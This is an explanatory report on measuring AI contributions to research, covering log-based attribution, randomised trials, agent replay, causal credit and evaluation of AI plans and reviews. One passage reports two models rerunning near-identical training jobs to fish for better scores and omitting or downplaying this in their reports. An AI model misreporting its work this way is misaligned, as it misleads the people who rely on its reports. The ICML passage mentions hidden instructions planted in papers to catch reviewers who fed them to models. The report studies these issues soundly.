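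In a user study, ten people each used a chatbot to plan a day trip for visiting parents. They rated their own contribution and the chatbot's from 1 to 5, looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and rated both again. Nine said CoTrace had helped them notice something new. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

The abstract reports that perceived contributions shifted by nearly 2 points. The largest shift was a 1.8-point fall in people's average rating of their own contribution to carrying out the goal. Their average rating of their own part in shaping the goal rose by 0.2, and that of the chatbot's part fell by 0.4. Individual ratings of the chatbot's part in shaping the goal changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell. The study therefore does not show that people generally underestimate how much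 an AI shapes their goals.

It is also unclear whether the second ratings were more accurate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have pulled participants' answers towards them. Showing some participants false scores would have tested this. One participant objected that CoTrace gave no credit for choosing among the chatbot's options, saying, "I guess it doesn't see the cognitive work". The survey had described execution as "determining where to go or not to go", which includes that kind of choice. Some of the 1.8-point fall may therefore reflect work that CoTrace cannot observe.

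An auditor would use CoTrace on other people's conversations. In a small test of this use, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and estimated how much two students had relied on AI for an assignment. After using CoTrace, they revised three of their four estimates and said the logs were quicker to understand. Neither changed a grade. One had given the first student 0 and the other had given that student 100, so they still disagreed about how much AI use was acceptable, even with better evidence of who did what.

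### Influence that CoTrace misses

CoTrace's instructions tell the judge not to treat advice or one-off decisions as requirements. If a researcher accepts an assistant's top three experiments, the choice of E9 over E7 may create no requirement, in which case the assistant gets no shaping credit for the ranking. If the assistant never mentions an experiment, there is no action to score.

The similarity filter can also remove real influence, because a short reply such as "skip it" may have too little in common with the requirement it prompts. Long conversations are also harder to trace, because later messages can incorporate the content of earlier ones. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's AI agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depends on a health reason the customer gave several turns before, but a single search through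 the conversation points to a message confirming the cancellation. Tracing the sources of each intermediate message in turn raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%, depending on the model.

Those figures concern the sources of a model's statements, so they do not measure CoTrace's error rate. But CoTrace also compares each requirement with all earlier turns in a single pass. Suppose an assistant argues early on that E7 would teach the team little, and an hour later summarises the "remaining options" without it. If the researcher then writes a requirement based on the summary, CoTrace may link the requirement to the summary but miss the earlier argument.

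Like any method that relies on logs, CoTrace also misses advice given outside them, and its formula doesn't account for what the researcher would have required without the assistant. In the worked example, the assistant would still score 3 for prompting the condition about different claims if the researcher had written that condition in a notebook the day before.

### Applying the method to laboratory logs

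A laboratory would first need the full text of its conversations and its staff's consent to use them this way. It would also have to link sessions, since a research goal may start in a meeting, pass through several people's chats and reach an agent as a finished instruction. If the laboratory analysed only the last session, it would credit the person who typed the instruction with any ideas that an AI had suggested to someone else earlier. The formula works for any number of speakers, but Kim and colleagues tested it only on two-party conversations.

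The judge's instructions would need to cover unstated choices in tool calls, one-off decisions and recommendations that people accept. Anthropic's classifier shows that a laboratory can attribute decisions in very many sessions. But Anthropic left non-interactive use out of that study, though it describes such use as a substantial share of activity. This gap could be large in AI research, because one instruction can start agents that plan and run experiments without further messages from a person.

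CoTrace used about 34,000 tokens per conversation on average, mostly to label influence. The conversations in its cost estimates had at most 60 messages. If new requirements keep appearing at the same rate, the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of a conversation's length. A week of agent logs would therefore cost far more to analyse, and a laboratory might cover only the conversations that preceded expensive decisions.

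The method would also need validation on the laboratory's own logs. Before seeing CoTrace's list, staff could look through a session's log and list the requirements they remember, which would reveal any the judge had missed. If a company used its own model to judge how much that model had contributed, an outside auditor would want to repeat part of the analysis with a different model. Eigner and colleagues recommend repeating their own audits on a sample with another model or a human reviewer, because an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work.

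The list of requirements, with the messages behind each, would be more useful to that auditor than the AI's overall share. In the worked example, where the share is 40%, the list would lead them to the remark about E7 and E9. It would still do so if the judge had labelled the remark as execution, which would have lowered the share to 29%.

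## Estimating what would have happened without the AI

Scores from conversation logs, such as CoTrace's, do not measure an AI's effect on the outcome. The effect of an AI's contribution is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If Y(1) is a team's outcome with an AI's plan and Y(0) is its outcome without the plan, the effect on that team is

Y(1) − Y(0)

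Nobody can observe the same team's outcome both with and without the plan, because a team that has read the plan cannot go back to not having read it. A randomised trial compares groups instead. If a coin flip decides which teams see the plan, the two groups should be similar in other respects, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the plan's average effect.

Anyone running such a trial must also decide what the comparison teams do without the AI. They might work alone, ask a colleague or use a different AI. If several AI systems would suggest much the same plan, removing one would change little, even if removing all of them would change a great deal.

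### A worked trial

Suppose an AI writes a plan that lists several options for a project, and a laboratory shows the plan to half of its teams. Of the teams that see the plan, 60% choose its first option. Of the others, 35% choose that option. Seeing the plan therefore raises the share of teams that choose the first option by 25 percentage points.

An auditor might also ask what share of the matching choices the plan caused. Out of every 100 teams that see the plan, 60 choose the first option, and about 35 would have chosen it anyway. The plan therefore caused about 25 of the 60 choices, or 42%. This assumes that the plan never leads a team to reject the option. If some teams reject it because an AI recommended it, more than 25 others must have chosen it because of the plan to produce the same totals.

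| Teams out of 100 | Plan puts nobody off | Plan puts off 10 | Plan puts off 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the option either way | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Choose it only if they see the plan | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Choose it only if they do not see the plan | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Never choose it | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Share of matching choices due to the plan | 42% | 58% | 100% |

All three columns fit the trial's results, so the trial shows only that the share is at least 42%. The middle column is plausible, though the last is far-fetched. Notes of what teams preferred before they saw the plan would help narrow the range by showing how many dropped the option afterwards.

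The number of teams the trial needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. For two groups of n teams each, with choice rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With rates of 60% and 35%, n is about 59. If the effect is only 5 points, from 35% to 40%, n rises to nearly 1,500, because an effect one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many teams.

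Even the estimate of the larger effect would be imprecise. With 59 teams in each group and exactly these results, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 to 42 points. Few laboratories have 118 teams facing the same choice, and a decision such as whether to scale up a training run may come up only a few times a year. Chan and colleagues recommend trials that compare people working with and without AI, partly to find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research. They warn that these trials take significantly more effort than staff surveys.

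### The peer-review trial at ICLR 2025

Conferences make thousands of similar decisions at once, so they can run trials that a laboratory cannot. At ICLR 2025, only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the AI's feedback on a review, and the feedback played no direct part in acceptance decisions. Any effect on whether a paper was accepted therefore had to come through the reviewer's comments or scores.

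Thakkar and colleagues randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were due to receive feedback. The feedback group had 22,467 reviews and the control group had 22,364. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a chain of five language-model steps checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed the chain to sharpen the reviewer's existing points without adding new ones.

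The revision rates given earlier, 26.6% with feedback and 9.4% in the control group, come from groups that are not quite comparable. The system gave no feedback on 3,521 reviews in the feedback group, mostly because it rated them good enough already, so those that got feedback were probably weaker than average. A fairer comparison includes all 22,467 reviews in the feedback group. Even if reviewers revised none of the 3,521, they revised 22.4% of the whole group, so the effect is at least 13 points. By the arithmetic in the worked trial, the feedback caused at least 58% of the revisions in that group.

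The effects became smaller further from the feedback itself:

| Outcome | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in review length | +21 words | +7 words |
| Average length of authors' replies | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to those replies | 116 words | 110 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The effect on review length is the 14-word difference between the groups. Reviews revised after feedback grew by 80 words on average, but reviewers who chose to revise may have been more conscientious to begin with. Reviewers who received feedback also changed their scores slightly more often during the discussion with authors (31.7% against 30.6%).

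Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, describe the lack of a clear effect on acceptance as consistent with the system's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers. But the trial does not rule out a modest effect. With about 3,850 papers in each of the three groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance runs from roughly −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. Larger effects on individual papers could also average out to near zero. For example, one paper might be rejected because of a sharper criticism while another is accepted because a misunderstanding was corrected, leaving the acceptance rate unchanged.

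### Replaying an agent's work

When AI agents do the work without people, researchers can come closer to observing both outcomes. They save the state of the work just before the plan appears, then let the agents continue with the plan and without it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of such methods, defines the effect of an event e as

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e)

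where τ is the full run and U is a score for its result. Instead of removing a plan, researchers can replace it with another or shuffle its steps.

One rerun is not enough, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that models running on a provider's servers vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them always choose the most likely next token. Rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. Researchers therefore have to compare success rates over many runs, using the same sample-size calculation as for teams. To detect a change in success rate from 35% to 60%, they would need about 59 runs with the plan and 59 without it.

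*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent on real bug reports, using four language models. The agent's standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and then test the patch. The researchers removed the plan, dropped or added steps, moved the patch ahead of the reproduction, or repeated the plan every five steps. Without a plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. Repeating the plan generally helped, and the researchers conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan.

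Their results also show that single runs can mislead. GPT-5 mini fixed 34 bugs without the plan that it had failed to fix with it, as if the plan had hindered it. When the researchers repeated the runs with the standard plan, just 4 of the 34 turned out to be bugs that the model consistently fixed only without the plan.

Removing all or part of a plan can also leave some of its influence in place or cause unrelated failures. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini followed much of the standard workflow even without instructions, probably because they had learned it in training. DeepSeek-R1 did badly when the plan left out the step of reproducing the bug, and in 349 cases it issued commands in the wrong format. Those failures are weak evidence about whether that step is useful.

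A logged plan may also have had little effect on what followed. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents using a general-purpose method of carrying out plans followed the structure of their declared plan in only 22–45% of runs. An auditor should therefore compare the plan with the agent's actions before running replays.

An auditor may also credit a change with an improvement that restarting alone would have produced. Canale and Soulis (2026) controlled for this in *ReplayRCA*. They asked AI models to find the decisive mistake in each of 62 failed runs by agents in a simulated online shop, and to replace one action. They then continued each run five times from the replacement and, as a placebo, five times from the original action, and subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's. With the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, the difference was 51.3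 points. When a strong model was forced to change only the last action, its score fell by 17.1 points, which suggests that the decisive mistake often came earlier.

If researchers rerun an agent from its second step, every later step can also turn out differently, so an unimportant second step may seem to matter. To find the step that settled the outcome, Shah looks for the latest one at which a fresh choice still changes it. For example, if rerunning a project from the choice of experiments changes the result, but rerunning from any later step does not, then that choice settled the result, which the earlier plan had left open.

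### Why replay fails when people take part

An auditor could rerun the AI's ranking of the ten experiments without the instruction to consider cost. Suppose E7 then comes second instead of E9. The rerun can't show which experiments the lead researcher would have chosen from the new list. The logged decision to run E4, E9 and E2 was a response to the old list, so reusing it would assume that the ranking had no effect, when the auditor is trying to test whether it did.

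Asking the lead researcher to choose again would not help much, because they remember the first list and know how the experiments turned out. A language model could stand in for the researcher, but the result would depend on whether the model is as easily influenced as the researcher. The auditor could show the two lists to other researchers who have seen neither, but this new trial would measure the ranking's effect on them rather than on the lead researcher.

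Actions in the outside world cause similar trouble. An agent cannot unsend an email, and rerunning the agent might send another. Shah excludes tools with real side effects. Canale and Soulis used a simulated shop, in which software checks that each restored state exactly matches the original.

Replay is still useful for the stretches of agent work between human messages. An auditor can hold the person's instruction fixed, remove the agent's plan and see whether the agent delivers a different report. This measures the plan's effect on the report, but the auditor would need other evidence of how the report affected the person's decision. As agents work for longer without human input, auditors will be able to replay more of a project, although rerunning a large training job dozens of times would usually cost far too much.

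### Cited sources and influential sources

Replay can also test a common kind of provenance record, the list of sources that an AI cites. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) defines the citation-influence gap as the mismatch between the sources an answer cites and the sources that changed it. The system gives a model a question and ten documents, then removes one document at a time and has the model answer again. It scores each document's influence from 0 to 1, with 80% of the score based on how much the answer's wording changes and 20% on how much its citations change.

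The question in their worked example was whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited the two documents that the benchmark lists as supporting evidence. An auditor who checked only the citations would have found nothing wrong, but the system rated one of the cited documents as having little influence and seven uncited documents as influential.

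The example illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common it is. Faizan and Alharthi left the removal tests out of their main run of 7,405 questions because the tests would have required roughly ten times as much computation. The ratings in the example are also less clear than they look, because the average influence score was 0.97, so even the document rated as weak must have scored at least 0.65. Removing any one of the ten documents seems to have changed most of the answer's wording, whether or not it changed the meaning. A placebo, such as reordering the documents, would show how much the wording changes even when no document is removed.

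*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It deleted documents one at a time from an AI agent's searches and replayed the rest of each search, producing 23,322 observations. One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. An early passage identified the governor as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party. A model given only this passage and the question could not answer, so a standard test would rate the passage as useless. But the agent needed the name for its next search, which found the answer.

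Such passages made up 35.7% of the documents the agent read, or 27.2% under another measure of apparent usefulness. Across all documents, how useful a document looked on its own was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with how much its removal affected the search. The agent used a small model, and the researchers counted a document as influential if removing it made the search even slightly worse on balance. They also compared each original search with only one replay, so some of these effects may be noise. Still, the governor example closely parallels a brainstorming session that supplies a project's idea but leaves no text in the paper.

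### When either contribution would have been enough

Removal tests can also miss influence. Suppose a colleague and an AI independently propose the same plan, and the team adopts it. Either proposal alone would have led the team to adopt the plan, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Under the but-for test, a contribution is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it, so neither proposal counts as a cause, even though the plan must have come from at least one of them.

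In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an influential alternative that lets an auditor imagine certain other changes before applying the but-for test. If the colleague had said nothing, the team would have adopted the plan only because the AI proposed it, so the AI's proposal counts as a cause. The colleague's proposal also counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

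Halpern later revised the account in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that the revised test allows an auditor to hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. The colleague did propose the plan, so an auditor testing the AI's proposal alone cannot assume that the colleague didn't. Under this definition, the two proposals together are the cause, and each is part of it.

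The revised test is more useful when one contribution comes before the other. Suppose the AI proposes the plan and the team adopts it before the colleague, who has the same plan in a notebook, can speak. Under the but-for test, the AI still made no difference, because the colleague would have proposed the plan a few minutes later. Under the revised test, the auditor can hold fixed that the colleague said nothing. The team would then have had no plan without the AI, so the AI's proposal was the cause. To apply the revised test, the auditor needs a record of who spoke first.

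Philosophers have not settled on one definition of causation. Beckers (2021) notes in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account. One rival, the NESS test, counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each of the two proposals would pass that test.

All of these tests give a yes or no answer. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make a contribution decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For the AI and the colleague, k is 1, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

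An auditor who does not know whether the colleague also proposed the plan can average the AI's responsibility over both possibilities, weighted by their probability. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) calls this average the degree of blame. If there is a 70% chance that the colleague also proposed the plan, the AI's degree of blame is 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.65.

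Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to the total effect. Each contribution's value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributions could arrive. Whichever proposal comes first, the AI's or the colleague's, adds the whole effect and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. In the 11–0 vote, the Shapley values would be 1/11 each, while the responsibilities of 1/6 add up to almost 2.

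The two halves can be misleading, because two contributions that are both essential also get one half each:

| Case | Without the AI | Without the colleague | Without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both propose the same plan | Plan adopted | Plan adopted | No plan | 1/2 each |
| Each supplies an essential half of the plan | No plan | No plan | No plan | 1/2 each |

A laboratory asking whether it depends on AI would reach opposite conclusions in these two cases. An auditor should therefore report what would happen without each contribution and without both, alongside any Shapley values. Shapley values also don't account for timing, so the colleague with the unread notebook would get half the credit for a plan they never mentioned.

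Shah tested Shapley values on an artificial example in which a failure required two mistakes. The estimates for the two mistakes were 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91. The method is harder to apply to real projects because each additional contribution doubles the number of combinations. Ten contributions have 1,024 combinations, and running each one 59 times would take about 60,000 runs. Shah reduces the number of runs by sampling, which makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

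### Spillovers between teams

Trials also go wrong when an AI's plan affects teams that were not supposed to see it. Suppose 40% of the comparison teams in the worked trial hear about the plan and respond as if they had read it. The share of all comparison teams choosing the first option rises from 35% to 45%, and the measured effect falls from 25 points to 15. The laboratory would then need about 170 teams in each group to detect the effect, instead of 59.

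If the laboratory knows how many teams in each group heard about the plan, it can correct the estimate by dividing the 15 points by 0.6, the difference in exposure between the groups, which gives 25 again. Exposure records could show how many teams learned of the plan through written messages, but they would not include the conversation over lunch.

Teams can affect each other without sharing ideas. If one team requests a large training run because of the plan, a comparison team may lose computing time it needed. The comparison team's results then no longer show what would have happened without the plan.

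Researchers could look for some spillovers in the ICLR trial, because a third of the papers had feedback on only half of their reviews. They could compare the control reviews of those papers with reviews of papers that received no feedback. A laboratory could instead randomise whole departments, so that teams that talk to each other either all see the plan or all work without it. But teams in one department tend to make similar choices, so each team adds less information. With five teams per department and a correlation of 0.2 between their choices, the worked trial would need about 106 teams from 22 departments in each group.

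### The disappearance of AI-free control groups

A trial of AI against no AI also needs people who will work without it. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied what happened when ICML asked reviewers to do so. They randomly assigned 1,686 of 16,877 papers whose authors would accept limited AI use by reviewers to a complete ban. Acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% for the other papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

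However, many reviewers ignored the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under it said they had used a language model, even though the survey excluded reviewers the conference had already caught. Among sampled reviews, Pangram classified 58.8% as human-written for papers moved to the ban, compared with 37.0% for papers that stayed under the permissive policy. Pangram can mistake polished human writing for AI text, so neither figure is reliable on its own. The conference also hid instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who gave the papers to a model, but this method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban.

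The researchers argue that the ban changed how much reviewers used AI, so disobedience alone cannot explain the lack of an effect. But if the ban changed AI use in only about a fifth of reviews, as Pangram's figures suggest, any effect of AI use on acceptance would appear at about a fifth of its true size. The trial is good evidence that this ban made little difference to decisions, but much weaker evidence that AI use itself makes little difference.

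AI laboratories would probably find it even harder to maintain such a group. A team at Anthropic that gave up Claude for a month would still work with code that Claude wrote and on projects that earlier AI advice may have shaped. Withholding AI can also lower the quality of the work, as the farming trial suggests, where specialists working without it had a high rate of serious flaws in their work. Managers may be unwilling to accept that on an expensive project.

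Laboratories can still randomise what the AI advises, as the farming trial did. Specialists in that trial took the agent's option 86% of the time, so reversing the advice changed the chance of their choosing a given option by about 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%. A laboratory could randomise the order of equally promising experiments in an AI's ranking with little harm to the research. This would measure how much the ranking affects which of those experiments people choose, but not which experiments they would have thought of without the AI.

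## Judging the quality of AI plans, reviews and experiment designs

Randomising an AI's ranking of experiments can show that the ranking changes which ones a team runs, but not whether the team runs better ones. Whether the chosen experiments succeed is weak evidence of their quality, because a poor plan can work if the problem is easy or the people carrying it out correct its mistakes. A sound plan can also fail, since nobody knows the result of a worthwhile experiment in advance.

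A team also can't learn from its results how the options that a plan excluded would have turned out, so those options are the hardest part to check. If E4, E9 and E2 lead to a good paper, the team will probably trust the next ranking more, although E7 might have led to a better paper. A team could publish respectable results for years while using a filter that discards its best ideas.

Researchers have therefore tested AI judgement directly, by comparing it with experts' choices or with results the AI has not seen.

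### Choosing the next step

Anthropic ran such a test on its own researchers' work with Claude Code between January and March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that set the session back. It showed various models only the work before the detour and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the AI's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step as better in 51% of cases and the later Mythos Preview's in 64%.

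The test favoured the models because it used moments when the researcher's next step was known to have gone badly, and almost any sensible suggestion has a good chance against such a step. Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a like-for-like comparison. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, it would beat researchers overall only if detours made up more than two-thirds of the moments. The test is better evidence that models are improving than that they choose next steps better than researchers do.

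Anthropic used the 127 moments to check for bias in the judge. The result is reassuring, because a judge that simply preferred Claude's ideas would have preferred them there too. But the judge had information about how the researcher's step had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. The judge could therefore prefer a suggestion that would also have wasted time, because it sounded better than a known mistake.

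An alternative is to score models by how often they agree with experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than guessing. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging research pitches in management. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better.

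Agreement with experts is a limited standard because experts can be wrong about which ideas will work. A model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

### Designing experiments for a fixed goal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores models by the results of the experiments they design. Its eight AI research tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and defending models against hostile prompts. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries out the experiments. The coding agent is the same in every run, so the tested model's programming skill matters much less. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI models.

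For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same budget, but no AI help with designing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. The measure of efficiency is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, to reach the same score

The multiplier is 2 if an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

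The interval is wide mainly because the multipliers varied between tasks, often by a factor of ten or more. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that Opus 5.5 would design experiments more efficiently than its own staff on a given problem.

The tasks also came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores. TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

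In the transcripts, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it had less basis for telling a real improvement from noise. An auditor could look for this weakness in any experiment design.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy is about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the highest that random variation allows. A laboratory could similarly have its AI record the result it expects from each experiment it recommends. Comparing these forecasts with the results of many experiments would show how well the AI understands the options it ranks, including any rejected ones that people later try.

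### Open-ended projects

Models have done much worse when they had to find a new idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human method that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

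Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical training jobs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. The reports also barely acknowledged the work that the methods drew on. An auditor who judged the research plans from the reports alone would have rated them too highly, but a log of every run would have exposed the reruns.

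In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of AI processing for each question, plus chips for experiments. They did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors were not neutral referees, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches.

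The logs are more useful here than the scores, because they show what the agents excluded. Researchers behind both original papers said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents began with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after tests too small to show whether they worked. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Viet Nguyen, an author of one original paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model and concluded that it contained no useful ones. The agents' papers reported these negative results as findings, so the good ideas appeared in them but looked like failures.

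Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation of results, and their agents mostly gave up attractive claims too readily. The two studies together cover three research questions. Developers have since released stronger models, but those models still fall short on professional work more generally. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met its standard for employees.

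### AI reviews of papers and code

Kirgis and colleagues also had AI systems review the agents' drafts. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But it listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight and responded mainly by adding caveats. A review can therefore contain the right criticism and still fail to improve the work. Kirgis and colleagues caution that because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

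Code provides more evidence, because bugs often cause visible failures. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which is encouraging because those bugs had got past the company's existing checks. But the estimate covers only changes that turned out to be harmful, so it does not show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms about harmless ones. Many false alarms could lead engineers to ignore the reviewer. If they acted on only half of its correct warnings, it would have prevented about a sixth of the bugs.

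Field studies measure how often developers act on AI code review comments. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools and found that the tools' effectiveness varied widely. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, included sample code or came from a review someone had requested.

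Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared AI reviewers with human ones in 300 open-source projects:

| Reviewer | Code suggestions | Adopted | Approximate number adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 25,673 | 56.5% | 14,500 |
| AI agent | 88,011 | 16.6% | 14,600 |

The AI agents had a large influence despite their low adoption rate, because they made so many suggestions that developers adopted about as many from them as from people. It is less clear whether the changes helped. Adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human ones did, but the extra code could be a needed safety check or clutter.

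Adoption is also an imperfect test of a comment's quality, since developers may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. An auditor could check how many of the roughly 73,400 AI suggestions that developers did not adopt concerned code that later failed. The auditor could use Anthropic's retrospective method in a similar way on warnings that engineers dismissed.

Approvals without comments need a separate check. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which the median proposed change had no comments on specific lines of code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research suggesting that reviewers are becoming less vigilant and approving more work without proper scrutiny. To judge an AI reviewer's approvals, an auditor would have to search a random sample of the approved changes for bugs that the reviewer missed.

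### Tracking defects

Chan and colleagues propose doing something similar for AI-generated research work in general. A company would take random samples of code changes, analyses of experimental data and logs of how an AI monitored a training run. For each item, it would record:

- whether a person reviewed it, and what kind of review it was
- how much AI helped with that review
- what defects people or software found
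- whether they found them during review, after review but before the work went into use, or later
- how serious the defects were.

The company would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find. Chan and colleagues' summary of the metric divides the results by level of oversight, while their fuller description divides them by severity. A company would need both, as an invented example shows:

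| Human review | Items | Defective, found during review | Defective, found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 100 | 4 | 8 |
| Detailed check | 100 | 15 | 3 |

The detailed check let through only three defective items and the quick look let through eight, although the carefully checked work looks worse by total, with 18 defective items against 12. If those three corrupted a major training run and the eight were spelling mistakes, the company would still have more reason to worry about the three.

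Even a fair count of this kind would not prove that detailed checks work better. Managers may reserve detailed checks for the riskiest work, which would make the checks look less effective than they are. Defects can also remain undiscovered, and Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

Outside code, people may not agree on what counts as a defect. A program that crashes is defective by almost any standard, but reasonable scientists can disagree about whether a paper's method is flawed, and the flaw may emerge long after publication. When an item combines human and AI work, auditors also have to decide whom to attribute a defect to. Chan and colleagues suggest labelling AI-written code with Cursor's format, but this would not cover plans.

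A laboratory could make the task easier by defining some defects as procedural failures. For example, a plan might count as defective if it omits a standard control, has no repeated runs or rejects an idea after a test too small to detect the expected effect. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied would have failed on the last point, whether or not their rejected ideas were good. However, a plan can satisfy all the procedural rules and still pursue a worthless question.

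### Trying rejected options

The most direct way to check an AI's rejections is to try some of them. Suppose an AI filter reduces 1,000 research ideas to 100, and an auditor has a team try 30 of the 900 discarded ideas, chosen at random. None succeeds. This might seem to vindicate the filter, but if a share p of the discarded ideas are good, the chance of finding none in 30 tries is about

(1 − p)^30

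That chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of tries, gives 10%. At 95% confidence, up to about a tenth of the discarded ideas could therefore still be good. The limit falls slowly as the team tries more:

| Discarded ideas tried, all unsuccessful | Most good ideas that could remain among the 900 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 84 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 300 | 7 |

If 20 of the 100 ideas that the filter kept turn out well, then given the 30 failures, the filter may have kept anywhere from 20 of 104 good ideas to all of them. An auditor could not tell the laboratory whether it was missing many good ideas.

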